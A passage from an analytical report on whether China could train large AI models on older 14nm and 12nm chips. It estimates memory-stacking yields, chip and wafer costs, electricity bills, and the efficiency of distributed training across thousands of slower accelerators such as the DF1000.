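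DRAM, the memory in these stacks, works less well when hot. It stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to keep refreshing, or rewriting, it. In d-Matrix's figures, the charge lasts 32 milliseconds at 85°C but only 4 at 105°C, so the chip has to refresh the memory eight times as often. Random errors also become more frequent. d-Matrix says it can keep the bandwidth lost to refreshing below 1.4%, but only with extra error correction and a careful arrangement of the data.

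The company concludes that liquid cooling can keep a single layer of memory below 100°C if the logic above it produces no more than 0.5 watts per square millimetre. The limit may be lower for taller stacks. A V100 at full power averages about 0.37 watts per square millimetre over its 815 mm² die, including the power used by its memory. A 700-watt H100 averages more than 0.8, so it would probably have to slow down under the same conditions.

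Older processes spread the same computation over more silicon, which makes them better suited to stacking in one respect. But a designer can't make up for needing more silicon by running a 14nm die much faster, because heat would then become the limit.

### Yield in a stack

A simple formula for the yield of a die is

*yield = e*<sup>−*AD*</sup>

where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. With an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 82% of 200 mm² dies would work.

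Stacking multiplies this yield by the yield of every other layer and bond. ifeng's *全球首颗大算力3D芯片！东方算芯DF1000发布* (2026) and *摆脱制程依赖！东方算芯3D AI芯片DF1000首次展出* (2026) both describe wafer-level stacking in the DF1000. This probably means that the factory joins whole wafers before cutting them, in which case a faulty memory die ruins the logic die it faces. The next table assumes that 90% of memory dies and 95% of bonds work.

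| Stack | Calculation | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
| Logic alone | 0.82 | 82% |
| Logic and one memory layer | 0.82 × 0.90 × 0.95 | 70% |
| Logic and two memory layers | 0.82 × (0.90 × 0.95)<sup>2</sup> | 60% |
| Logic and four memory layers | 0.82 × (0.90 × 0.95)<sup>4</sup> | 44% |

The later ifeng report describes a three-layer structure for the DF1000. If that means one layer of logic and two of memory, the fab in this example would need 37% more logic wafers than without stacking, plus the memory wafers. An 800 mm² logic die would have a much lower yield. Only 45% would work before stacking, and about a third afterwards, even if the memory yield stayed the same.

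Manufacturers can reduce these losses by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones, though aligning many separate dies is slower than aligning two wafers. They can also build in spares. d-Matrix's memory die has 840 independent blocks, called banks, but needs only 768. If each bank had a 1% chance of failing, only about one die in 4,600 would be perfect, but nearly every die would have enough working banks. If such repairs raised memory yield to 98%, the share of three-layer stacks in the table that work would rise from 60% to 71%.

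### Several dies in one package

Splitting a large processor into chiplets raises yield. Four 200 mm² dies contain as much silicon as one 800 mm² die, but a defect ruins only a quarter of it. The fab can test each die and discard the bad ones, so at the same defect rate, 82% of the silicon is usable instead of 45%. Some packages will fail during assembly, but if each of the four attachments succeeds 99% of the time, 96% of the packages work and 79% of the silicon still ends up in working processors.

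Chiplets also allow a processor to be larger than the maximum size of a single die. A standard lithography machine can print an area of about 858 mm² in one exposure, and a 14nm chip needs several times as much area as a 5nm chip for the same circuits. The 12nm MN-Core, for instance, has four large dies.

A package of chiplets needs as much energy for arithmetic as one large die would, and slightly more for communication because signals travel farther between dies than within one. The benefit is a faster package with shorter links than separate chips would have.

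The Chinese Academy of Sciences has tried chiplets on an even older process. In *The Big Chip* (2023), researchers at its Institute of Computing Technology described a 22nm processor with 16 chiplets of 16 cores each, which they said could grow to 100 chiplets, or 1,600 cores. These general-purpose cores use RISC-V, an open instruction set, and lack the large matrix units of an AI accelerator. The project shows that Chinese engineers can divide a 22nm processor among many dies, but it doesn't indicate how fast a 22nm training chip would be.

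### A whole wafer as one processor

In 2019 Cerebras, a Californian company, introduced its first Wafer-Scale Engine, a wafer-sized chip that TSMC made at 16nm. The chip covered 46,225 mm², more than 50 times the area of Nvidia's V100, and had 400,000 small cores. Signals between cores stayed on the silicon, so the chip avoided the slower links that join ordinary accelerators. TSMC had to adapt its process to print wires across the gaps where a saw would normally separate the dies.

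A chip the size of a wafer will always have defects, about 46 fatal ones at a rate of 0.1 per square centimetre. Cerebras made each core so small that a defect usually disables only one, then added 1–1.5% spare cores and extra wires to route around the faults. With 400,000 cores, even 1% provides 4,000 spares, far more than 46 defects would use up. The design therefore tolerates a much higher defect rate than an ordinary large die does, which could make it useful to a fab with poor yield.

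However, the wafer did not save energy on arithmetic. *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (2020), by engineers from Cerebras and a US government laboratory, reports that the machine ran a physics problem at 860 trillion FLOP/s, about a third of its peak, which implies a peak of about 2,600 trillion FLOP/s. The whole system drew up to 20 kilowatts, so its peak speed per watt was 0.13 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia's server with eight V100s had a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and drew up to 3.5 kilowatts, or 0.29 trillion FLOP/s per watt.

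Peak speed understates the wafer's advantage on physics problems of this kind. Conventional supercomputers usually run them at a few percent of peak speed because the processors have to wait for data. Processors wait much less during large matrix multiplications, so the wafer's advantage in AI training should be smaller.

Cutting the wafer into separate chips would also have given more peak computing power than Cerebras's single large chip. About 60 V100 dies fit on a 300mm wafer. If half of them worked, they would reach about 3,750 trillion FLOP/s together. Cerebras used much of its chip's area for memory and internal links.

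Even so, the wafer held only 18 GB of memory. Baidu estimated that training a GPT-3-sized model entirely on such wafers would take about 117 of them. Cerebras later moved the weights of large models to separate memory units and streamed them to the wafer as needed. It also made its second engine at 7nm and its third at 5nm, so even the company with the most experience of wafer-sized chips wanted better transistors.

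### The DF1000

Dongfang Suanxin combines stacked memory with what it calls a software-defined chip, which has circuits that software can rearrange for different tasks. Wei has worked on this idea at Tsinghua University since 2006. Cao (2026) reports in *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls* that he heads the company while serving as vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. The company was founded in May 2024, so he already had a commercial interest in bonded 14nm chips when he promoted them in 2025.

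The DF1000's main specifications appear in TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026). All of them come from the company.

| | V100 | DF1000 (claimed) | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12nm | 14nm | 5nm-class |
| Peak 16-bit TFLOP/s | 125 | 520 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 0.9 | 6.4 | 3.35 |
| Links to other chips, GB/s | 300 | 900 | 900 |
| Watts | 300 | Not given | 700 |
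| Die area, mm² | 815 | Not given | Just over 800 |

Eastmoney's *东方算芯展出DF1000* (2026) reports that the company behind the DF1000 displayed the slogan "14nm≈4nm" at its stand at a Shanghai trade show. The company's own figures support that claim for memory bandwidth and links, but they put the chip's arithmetic speed at 53% of an H100's. The DF1000's only published speed is for BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. If the chip has no faster 8-bit mode, it would reach only about a quarter of the speed of an H100 training in 8-bit.

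The bandwidth claim is the most plausible. d-Matrix expects about 33 GB per second from each square millimetre of its stack, so 200 mm² could provide 6.4 TB per second. The logic die in Raptor, the d-Matrix accelerator, is 4nm-class, but the comparison is still useful because Raptor's bandwidth comes mainly from the memory and the connections.

The speed of 520 trillion FLOP/s is also plausible if the DF1000 has several logic dies, since MN-Core reached almost exactly the same speed with four. Scaling up the V100 to that speed would take about 3,400 mm² of logic. Scaling the H100's circuits back to 16nm, using the areas in *Defying Moore*, gives roughly 2,300 mm² before allowing for a slower clock. The claim would be extraordinary for a single die, since only the simulated Galileo chip has come close to that speed on one 12nm die.

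Without a power figure, an inspector can't tell how efficient the chip is. The next table shows how much power it would draw at several known or claimed efficiencies, and how much logic area it would need to stay within d-Matrix's heat limit.

| Assumed efficiency | TFLOP/s per watt | Watts at 520 TFLOP/s | Minimum area, mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.42 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| H100 design remade at 14nm | 0.47 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
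| MN-Core | 1.05 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wei's 2025 claim, if 16-bit | 2.0 | 260 | 520 |

Until someone measures the chip's power use, 500 to 1,250 watts seems a reasonable range. The later ifeng report calls the 520 trillion FLOP/s a measured result but doesn't say who measured it or on what task. None of the July reports cites an independent test.

### Wei's 2025 efficiency claim

The last row of that table comes from a speech covered in Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon*. Wei claimed 120 trillion FLOP/s at 2 trillion FLOP/s per watt, which implies a 60-watt chip. He didn't give the numerical precision, and both figures would represent very different performance at different precisions.

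Wei's chip, at 120 trillion FLOP/s, would be less than half as fast as the A100, which reaches 312 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware describes the chip's figure as much higher than the A100's, but that is true only for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, in which the A100 reaches 19.5 trillion.

The claimed efficiency of 2 trillion FLOP/s per watt is most plausible as an 8-bit figure. It would then correspond to about 1 trillion per watt in 16-bit, close to what MN-Core achieves at 12nm. That would be good for the chip's process but well short of Nvidia's 4nm chips. If the claim were for 16-bit, the chip would be nearly five times as efficient as the V100 and almost as efficient as the 350-watt H100. A 32-bit figure would be even harder to believe.

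### Training, deliveries and successors

Reports disagree on whether the DF1000 can train large models well. ServerNews calls it suitable for training, and UDN's *陸自研大模型訓練AI晶片 下半年供上海企業和高大學使用* (2026) quotes Wei as expecting cloud training to be one of its main uses. Agarwal, in *AI Chip Stacks Memory Directly on Compute Layer*, describes it as an inference chip that trails high-end accelerators at training. China Daily's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026) contradicts itself by presenting training as the purpose of the next generation but quoting Wei as saying that the current chips focus on training.

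The calculations don't rule out using the DF1000 for training. It supports the right number format, and its claimed peak speed is four times the V100's, so some of the disagreement may be about whether it is competitive. At 35% utilisation, about 640 DF1000s would complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit, in 100 days. The 512-chip cluster that the company offers would take about 124 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 320,000 chips for 100 days. These estimates rely on the company's peak speed figure and an assumed utilisation, because the company has not published a training run that would show the actual utilisation.

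Accounts of deliveries are equally inconsistent. TrendForce reported in mid-July that the chip was ready for mass production and the company expected to ship it by the end of 2026. Three days later, staff at the trade show said mass-production deliveries had already started, according to Eastmoney. Yeniçağ's *Küresel ambargolara yerli mimariyle yanıt* also reports that shipments have begun. Wei had said companies and universities in Shanghai would get the first chips in the second half of the year. None of these reports names a customer or gives the number of chips delivered, so as of early October 2026 they show that the company has a chip to exhibit, but not that it can make thousands.

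Producing the chips in volume is harder because of the domestic supply chain. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese foundries, including SMIC, have strong 14nm-class production lines but that bonding logic to memory at scale would be new for them. A working chip could be shown at a trade show even if yields were too low for volume production.

The company plans two successors, the DF2000 and the DF3000. ifeng gives the fourth quarters of 2026 and 2027 for them, while DonanımHaber's *Çin'den yarı iletken devrimi* gives early 2027 and 2028. Wei told China Daily that the next generation would tape out by the end of 2026, meaning that engineers would finish the design and send it for manufacture by then. If so, the company could announce the DF2000 this year but could hardly deliver it in quantity.

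ServerNews reports that the DF2000 will still be a 14nm chip but will reach 1,000 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit and twice that in 8-bit. Unless its circuits use less energy per operation, doubling the 16-bit speed will also double the power, to between 1,000 and 2,500 watts on the estimates above. According to TrendForce, Wei acknowledged that stacking several layers of silicon often lowers yield, and that limited access to advanced nodes remains the Chinese industry's fundamental constraint and caps performance.

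## What does AI computing cost on older and newer processes?

Low yields raise the cost of each working chip, but a 14nm wafer is so much cheaper than a 5nm one that a fab can discard many more dies for the same money. The costs of memory, packaging, design and electricity also vary with the process node, and some of them are lower on the older one.

The cost also depends on who is paying, because a company that buys accelerators pays both TSMC's and Nvidia's profit margins, while a government with its own fab pays neither. TSMC (2026) reported an operating margin of 60.3% for the second quarter of 2026. At that average margin, a wafer it sells for $17,000 costs it about $6,700. Nvidia's H100 sold for $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI, although its main parts cost roughly $4,000 on the estimates below.

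### CSET's 2020 model

The most widely quoted wafer prices come from Khan and Mann's 2020 report for CSET, which estimated them from TSMC's investment and accounts. The table lists CSET's figures beside the transistor costs from *Defying Moore*, the study that argues for specialised 12nm chips.

| Process | CSET, price per wafer | CSET, price per chip | CSET, chip price relative to 16/12nm | *Defying Moore*, transistor cost relative to 12nm |
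|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12nm | $3,984 | $331 | 1.00 | 1.00 (12nm) |
| 10nm | $5,992 | $274 | 0.83 | – |
| 7nm | $9,346 | $233 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 5nm | $16,988 | $238 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

CSET's chip prices evidently compare equal numbers of transistors. Dividing wafer price by chip price gives 71 chips per wafer at 5nm and 12 at 16/12nm, so each older "chip" takes up about six times as much silicon. The 5nm chip was a die of about 600 mm², and the same circuits at 16/12nm would need roughly 3,600 mm², or several large dies. On these figures, a 16/12nm transistor costs 1.4 times as much as a 5nm one.

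*Defying Moore* implies a larger penalty of 1.9 at 12nm, but its price data are weak. They appear to come from a press article of April 2019, before 5nm production began. They put a 5nm wafer at only 2.1 times the price of a 12nm one, while CSET's ratio is 4.3. The columns in *Defying Moore* are also inconsistent, since its wafer price and area for 5nm multiply to 0.46, not 0.52.

Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, criticised CSET's method. CSET wrote off about 25% of the remaining capital each year at every node and assumed that other costs and profit stayed in fixed proportion to capital. TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years and buildings over ten. Once a fab has paid off its equipment, the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half, and TSMC keeps much of the saving as profit. Jones concluded that CSET's prices were too low at 90nm and too high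 at 5nm, though not by an order of magnitude. He sells a competing cost model, but the accounting point is sound. Correcting both prices would make the oldest chips look worse to a buyer. But a government that already owns a paid-off 14nm fab would get its wafers for much less than the $3,984 CSET estimated.

### Where the factor of 33 comes from

Buteau, summarising a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu, repeats a much larger estimate of the penalty, in which leading-node AI chips are about 33 times as cost-effective as trailing-node ones once electricity is included. The estimate probably comes from CSET's model, which has the same cost categories. Buteau doesn't name the trailing node and warns against treating the number as a constant.

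The trailing node is very unlikely to be 16/12nm. On CSET's figures, silicon costs 1.4 times as much at 16nm as at 5nm, and TSMC's power claims imply that each operation uses 3.4 to 4.1 times as much energy. The ratio for silicon and energy costs combined can't exceed the larger of the two separate ratios, so the total should be at most about four times as high. Even at 28nm, TSMC's claims give an energy ratio of no more than 14. A factor of 33 suggests an older node, most likely 90nm, which Jones's critique shows was in CSET's price table.

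The claim of a tenfold penalty has a similar problem, because it doesn't measure the cost of using 16nm, 14nm or 12nm instead of 5nm. Khan (2020), in *Why AI Chips Matter*, a short companion to the CSET report, says state-of-the-art chips are at least ten times as cost-effective as similar old ones over three years. But he defines "state-of-the-art" as 16nm and below, which includes the V100.

### Wafer prices in 2025 and 2026

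Wafer prices at the newest nodes have risen well above CSET's range. A SemiWiki post puts a 3nm wafer at about $20,000, while PhoneArena puts it at $25,000–27,000. Both give about $30,000 for 2nm. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reports that TSMC has since told customers to expect increases on all nodes at 7nm and below.

Current prices for 14nm are harder to establish. Live in the Future's *A Chinese Startup Built an AI Chip on 14nm*, a blog post about the DF1000, gives $3,500–4,000 for a 14nm wafer and roughly $17,000 for a TSMC 5nm-class wafer. These figures are so close to CSET's that they may repeat its 2020 model. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has raised its prices this year but says they remain far below industry leaders' prices, according to Design & Reuse's *SMIC lifts prices due to AI demand* (2026).

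If a 12nm wafer sells for $4,000 and a 5nm wafer for $17,000, the areas in *Defying Moore* imply that a 12nm transistor would cost only 7% more than a 5nm one. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* goes further and says the cost per transistor stopped falling at 28nm. That seems too strong given TSMC's advertised densities. A 5nm chip fits about ten times as many transistors into the same area as a 28nm chip, so a 28nm wafer would have to sell for around $1,700 to match 5nm's cost per transistor. Still, the old rule that each new process makes transistors much cheaper has clearly weakened. Building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5nm and will cost $28–30 billion at 2nm, according to Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*.

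### From a wafer to a finished accelerator

About 60 dies the size of a V100 or H100 fit on a wafer. With 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, 45% of them would work, giving 27 good dies per wafer. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) models a similar yield, 48%, for an 826 mm² die at 7nm.

The next table adds HBM at $35 per gigabyte and packaging at $600, the midpoints of Live in the Future's estimates for the H100. These are a blogger's figures, but Epoch AI also identifies HBM as the most expensive component of an AI chip.

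| | V100-class chip, 12nm | H100, 5nm-class |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | $4,000 | $17,000 |
| Logic die | $150 | $630 |
| HBM | $1,120 (32 GB) | $2,800 (80 GB) |
| Packaging | $600 | $600 |
| **Total for parts** | **$1,870** | **$4,030** |
| Peak 16-bit TFLOP/s | 125 | 989 |
| Logic cost per TFLOP/s | $1.20 | $0.64 |
| **Parts cost per TFLOP/s** | **$15** | **$4.10** |

Per unit of computing, the V100-class chip's logic costs nearly twice as much as the H100's, and its parts as a whole cost 3.7 times as much. Most of that gap comes from needing eight packages, each with its own memory, to do the work of one H100. Doubling the wafer price, or halving the yield, would add only 8% to the V100-class chip's cost.

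A designer could narrow the gap by putting four V100-class dies in one package with 80 GB of shared memory. If the packaging still cost $600, the parts would cost about $8 per TFLOP/s, twice as much as the H100's. A package that large would probably cost more, so an older-process chip with HBM may cost two to four times as much per TFLOP/s as the H100.

These figures exclude the cost of boards, servers and networking, which is also lower per TFLOP/s for the faster chip. Every $1,000 spent on them per chip adds $8 per TFLOP/s to the cost of a V100-class cluster and $1 per TFLOP/s to that of an H100 cluster.

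Based on selling prices, the improvement over time looks much steeper. According to Epoch AI, the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the 16nm P100, which Nvidia launched at $5,700 in 2016. In 16-bit arithmetic alone, the gain is only about ninefold, based on peak speeds and prices. The rest seems to come from counting the H100's 8-bit mode. The P100 also lacked the V100's matrix circuits. In another analysis, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's recent GB300 at 37 times the P100's cost-effectiveness. Neither ratio measures how much computation per dollar a modern design would lose if it were made at 16nm.

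### Design costs favour the older process

Designing a chip costs the same whether a fab makes a thousand of them or a million. International Business Strategies, a market research firm, put the design cost at $62.9 million for a 28nm chip and $476 million for a 5nm one, according to Futu's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?*. CSET's full cost of $426 for its 5nm chip includes $80 for assembly and testing and about $108 that is presumably for design. That design figure only makes sense if the designer sells millions of chips.

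A secret project would make far fewer chips. A 100-day run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needs about 26,500 V100s or 3,300 H100s. If a 14nm design cost $100 million, a plausible figure between the costs of 28nm and 5nm designs, it would add $3,800 to the cost of each of the 26,500 chips, twice the cost of the parts. A new 5nm design would add $144,000 to the cost of each of the 3,300 chips.

Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues studied this trade-off for specialised data-centre chips and found that choosing an older node is one of the main ways to keep one-off costs low enough for a project to be worthwhile. Photomasks are a small part of those costs. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension*, a 2020 paper by the developers of the 40nm Sunrise chip, estimates standard one-off manufacturing costs, mainly masks, at $7 million for a chip at 16nm, $15 million at 12nm and $24 million at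 7nm.

### The electricity bill

Suppose each V100 draws 0.6 kilowatts, twice its rated power, to cover its share of the servers, networking and cooling. The 26,500 chips would use 38 GWh in 100 days, which costs about $3 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. H100s at twice their rated power would use 11 GWh. The full bill for the run, without servers or networking, looks like this:

| | V100-class chips | H100s |
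|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $4 million | $2 million |
| HBM | $30 million | $9 million |
| Packaging | $16 million | $2 million |
| Electricity | $3 million | $1 million |
| **Total before design** | **$53 million** | **$14 million** |
| New chip design | $100 million (assumed) | $476 million |
| **Total with design** | **$153 million** | **$490 million** |

The older process could therefore be cheaper for a government that has to design its own chip for a single cluster, even though each unit of computing costs nearly four times as much to produce. The advantage disappears if the government already has a 5nm-class design or spreads the design cost over a very large number of chips.

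Both totals apply only if the fab already exists. CSET put the capital cost of 16/12nm capacity at $11,220 for each wafer processed per year, so a new fab making 10,000 wafers a month would cost about $1.3 billion, far more than the cluster.

Electricity would remain a minor cost even at 28nm. If a 28nm chip uses six times the energy of a 5nm-class chip, the working estimate here, an H100 design remade at 28nm would use about 67 GWh for the same run, which would cost $5 million.

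According to CSET's summary of the Khan and Mann report, older AI chips incur energy costs that "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels". Electricity matters much more to a company that runs its chips for years. The table compares V100-class chips at the cost of their parts, which a state producer would pay, with H100s at their selling price, which a commercial buyer would pay.

| Time in continuous use | Electricity per V100-class chip | Share of parts plus electricity | Electricity per H100 | Share of selling price plus electricity |
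|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | $115 | 6% | $270 | 1% |
| 1 year | $420 | 18% | $980 | 3% |
| 4 years | $1,680 | 47% | $3,920 | 10% |

Epoch AI found that leading AI chips since the V100 were used to train frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after release. Over four years, electricity for the V100-class chip would cost nearly as much as its parts, a serious expense but one that most states would consider affordable.

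A company would lose more from the computing it couldn't sell. The 16 megawatts that power 26,500 V100s could instead run about 11,400 H100s, at 3.4 times the total speed. If the company can't get a bigger power supply, every old chip uses electricity that a new one would use more profitably. A government that wants one model and isn't competing for customers doesn't face that loss.

Kumar (2025), an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues that advanced chips "simply reduce the cost of AI" and that export controls on them therefore can't stop China from succeeding. His argument holds for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, where using older chips adds tens of millions of dollars, a small sum for most defence ministries. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take 100 times as many chips, with about $5 billion of parts and $300 million of electricity. A large state could still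 afford that, but it would also need 1.6 gigawatts of power and HBM for 2.6 million chips, and under a treaty, money alone might not be enough to get either.

### Is 14nm cheaper than 4nm?

Live in the Future claims, contrary to CSET, that a 14nm chip with stacked memory could cost less per TFLOP/s than an H100. It estimates that the parts cost $280–520 for the 14nm chip and $3,400–4,450 for the H100. Dividing the midpoints by speed gives $3.33 per TFLOP/s for the 14nm chip and $7.88 for the H100, or 2.4 times as much. The comparison rightly leaves out Nvidia's selling price, because at $34,000 the H100 costs $34 per TFLOP/s, and even a plain V100-class chip priced at the cost of its parts would look cheap beside it.

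However, the post lists the H100 at 495 TFLOP/s, half its 16-bit speed. With the correct figure, the H100 costs $3.94 per TFLOP/s and the 14nm chip's advantage shrinks to 18%, much less than the uncertainty in the other inputs. The 14nm chip's speed of 120 TFLOP/s comes from Wei's 2025 speech, which didn't specify the precision. The post also assumes 400 mm² of logic, half the area that the V100 and each MN-Core die needed for about the same speed. It prices the memory as an ordinary commodity, at $2–5 per gigabyte, but data-centre demand has since made ordinary memory scarce. The American memory maker Micron has decided to wind down its consumer business to serve larger customers, according to FAI's *You're Worried About the Wrong Chips* (2026).

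The developers of the Sunrise chip bonded 40nm logic to 38nm memory and reported a cost of $0.43 per trillion operations per second, less than any of three rival chips made on newer processes. The rivals did not use this stacking, and their costs fell with each newer process, from $2.47 at 16nm to $1.19 at 12nm and $0.66 at 7nm, based on the Sunrise developers' own estimates of the rivals' die costs.

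Dongfang Suanxin has since claimed 520 TFLOP/s for the DF1000, which allows a better test. To match the H100's parts cost of $4.10 per TFLOP/s, the whole chip could cost at most about $2,100. Scaling up from the V100 gives 3,400 mm² of logic, which would cost about $370 if made as 200 mm² dies, with the stacking losses estimated earlier. Memory would add $400 if the chip had 80 GB at $5 per gigabyte. Bonding and packaging would then have to cost less than about $1,350, or less than about $550 if a shortage tripled the memory price.

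Live in the Future allows $200–400 for bonding and packaging a chip with 400 mm² of logic. If this cost rises in proportion to area, bonding and packaging the DF1000 would cost $1,700–3,400, and the chip would cost more per TFLOP/s than an H100. If it stays near $400 per chip, the DF1000 would cost a little over half as much per TFLOP/s as an H100. The actual cost depends on how well Chinese factories can bond logic to memory in volume.

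## Can many weak chips train one model efficiently?

A large training run needs thousands of DF1000s, which lose time whenever they wait for each other. The chip counts so far are based on 26,500 V100s and 3,300 H100s both reaching 35% of their peak speed. That may overstate the V100s' performance, because splitting a job among eight times as many chips can make them wait more often.

### How developers divide a training run

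In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the real text. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate gradients, which show how far and in which direction to adjust each weight. They adjust the weights before starting the next batch. Developers have four main ways to split this work among chips, and large training runs combine several.

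| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What it sends to others |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model, with its own share of the batch | Its gradients, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of successive layers | Results to the next block, and gradients back to the previous one |
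| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Each token's data, to the chip with the right expert and back |

In data parallelism, the chips add up their gradients so that every copy of the model makes the same adjustment. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that each chip has to receive about two numbers for every gradient it holds, however many copies take part. Tensor parallelism uses the same kind of exchange inside every layer, so it usually moves much more data.

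Scaling efficiency measures how much speed a cluster loses by dividing the work:

*scaling efficiency = speed of n chips ÷ (n × speed of one chip)*

At 100% scaling efficiency, doubling the number of chips halves the training time. Scaling efficiency is separate from utilisation. If one chip alone reaches 40% of its peak and the cluster's scaling efficiency is 75%, the cluster's utilisation is 30%.

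### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters in batches of 4 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, each step takes 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. A cluster of 26,000 V100-class chips at 35% utilisation would finish each step in about 2.1 seconds.

Training stores roughly 16 bytes per parameter: a 16-bit weight and gradient, a 32-bit copy of the weight, and two 32-bit running averages. That comes to 1.6 TB, or 25 GB per chip if 64 chips share it. A 32 GB V100 then has some room left for intermediate results. The cluster can hold 406 copies of the model, and each copy processes about 9,850 tokens per step.

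Each chip holds 3.1 GB of gradients and receives twice that, 6.2 GB, when the copies combine them. Receiving that data evenly over the step requires a connection of about 24 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). The real requirement is higher, because the last gradients appear only at the end of the step. Nvidia's V100 servers had about 50 Gbit/s of network capacity per chip.

Traffic inside each 64-chip group is heavier. Assume the model has 80 layers, each 10,240 numbers wide. Eight chips in one server share each layer, and eight servers hold ten layers each. According to Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, tensor parallelism then makes each chip exchange this many numbers per layer:

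*8 × tokens × width × (t − 1) ÷ t*

Here *t* is the number of chips sharing a layer. The total is about 14 GB per chip per step. Links inside a V100 server carry 150 GB per second in each direction, so the exchange takes about a tenth of a second. It would take 2.3 seconds over the network between servers, which is longer than the whole step. Chips that share a layer therefore need to be in the same server or have equally fast links between servers.

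An H100 has more memory, so 32 of them can hold a copy of the model. The next table compares the two clusters.

| | 26,000 V100-class chips | 3,300 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 2.1 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Chips per copy of the model | 64 | 32 |
| Copies of the model | 406 | 103 |
| Tokens per copy per step | 9,850 | 38,800 |
| Gradient data received per chip | 6.2 GB | 12.5 GB |
| Tensor data received per chip | 14 GB | 111 GB |
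| Pipeline data received per chip | up to 0.4 GB | up to 1.6 GB |
| Average network speed for gradients | 24 Gbit/s | 48 Gbit/s |
| Network speed of Nvidia's servers, per chip | 50 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s |

A slower chip can stay busy with slower links. Each V100-class chip needs half the network speed of an H100 for gradients and an eighth of the link speed for tensor data. But the whole V100 cluster moves four times as much gradient data as the H100 cluster and needs eight times as many network connections, so its network could cost more.

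In the original servers, gradients would use about half of a V100's network capacity but only an eighth of an H100's. The V100's disadvantage comes from the networks Nvidia sold in 2017, not from its 12nm process. A government that could get faster network equipment could pair it with V100-class chips.

### Too little work for each chip

Pipeline parallelism wastes time in every step. Chips with the later layers have nothing to do until the first text reaches them, and they fall idle again at the end while the gradients travel back to the first layers. Developers reduce the waste by cutting the batch into pieces called microbatches, which follow each other through the pipeline. Narayanan and colleagues give the ratio of idle time to working time as

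*(p − 1) ÷ m*

where *p* is the number of blocks of layers and *m* is the number of microbatches.

The larger number of chips reduces efficiency most by increasing idle time. When 4 million tokens are divided among 406 copies of the model, each copy on the V100 cluster gets about 4.8 sequences of 2,048 tokens. If each microbatch is one sequence and the pipeline has eight blocks, the chips are idle for about 1.5 times as long as they are working (7 ÷ 4.8). On the H100 cluster, each copy has 19 sequences and four blocks, so the ratio is 0.16 (3 ÷ 19). With the same batch and the same number of chips per layer, this ratio grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips, whatever the size of the model.

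A larger batch would give every chip more to do, but the extra work helps only up to a point. The gradient from one batch is an estimate based on a sample of text, and a larger sample makes it less noisy. Beyond a level called the critical batch size, the noise is low enough that extra text adds little. In the standard approximation, doubling the batch from that level doubles the computation in each step but increases the progress per step by only a third.

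Researchers disagree about how quickly the critical batch size grows as training runs get larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of the total computation, while DeepSeek, in an analysis they cite, found something close to the cube root. A run 1,000 times larger could therefore use a batch about 3 times larger by the first estimate and 10 times larger by the second, and both increases are far smaller than the growth in the number of chips.

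Better scheduling can recover much of the lost time. Interleaving gives each chip several separate blocks of layers instead of one long block, so text reaches every chip sooner. With sequences of 1,024 tokens and five short blocks on each chip, idle time on the V100 cluster would fall to about a sixth of working time. Pipeline traffic would rise fivefold but would still be much smaller than gradient traffic.

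A developer could also link more chips directly. If 32 chips instead of 8 shared each layer, the pipeline would need only two blocks, and idle time would fall to about a fifth of working time even with the longer sequences. But each chip would exchange 62 GB of tensor data per step, which would take 0.4 seconds on V100 links and offset part of the gain.

Sending gradients through more chips adds hardly any delay. If the data travels around a ring of 406 chips, it makes 810 hops per step. At 5 microseconds per hop, that adds 4 milliseconds to a 2.1-second step.

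### More chips, more failures

In ordinary training, one broken chip can stop the whole cluster. If every chip has the same chance of failing, the average time between failures is

*average time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips*

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) assumes that each chip has one interruption a year. At that rate, a cluster of 26,000 chips would have an interruption every 20 minutes, and a cluster of 3,300 would have one every 2.7 hours.

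The time lost to chip failures depends on how quickly the cluster restarts. Google's simulations imply a loss of about 1.4 minutes per failure, so a cluster of 26,000 chips would lose roughly 6% of its time and one of 3,300 chips less than 1%. If an inexperienced team needed ten minutes for each restart, the larger cluster would lose a third of its time and the smaller one 6%.

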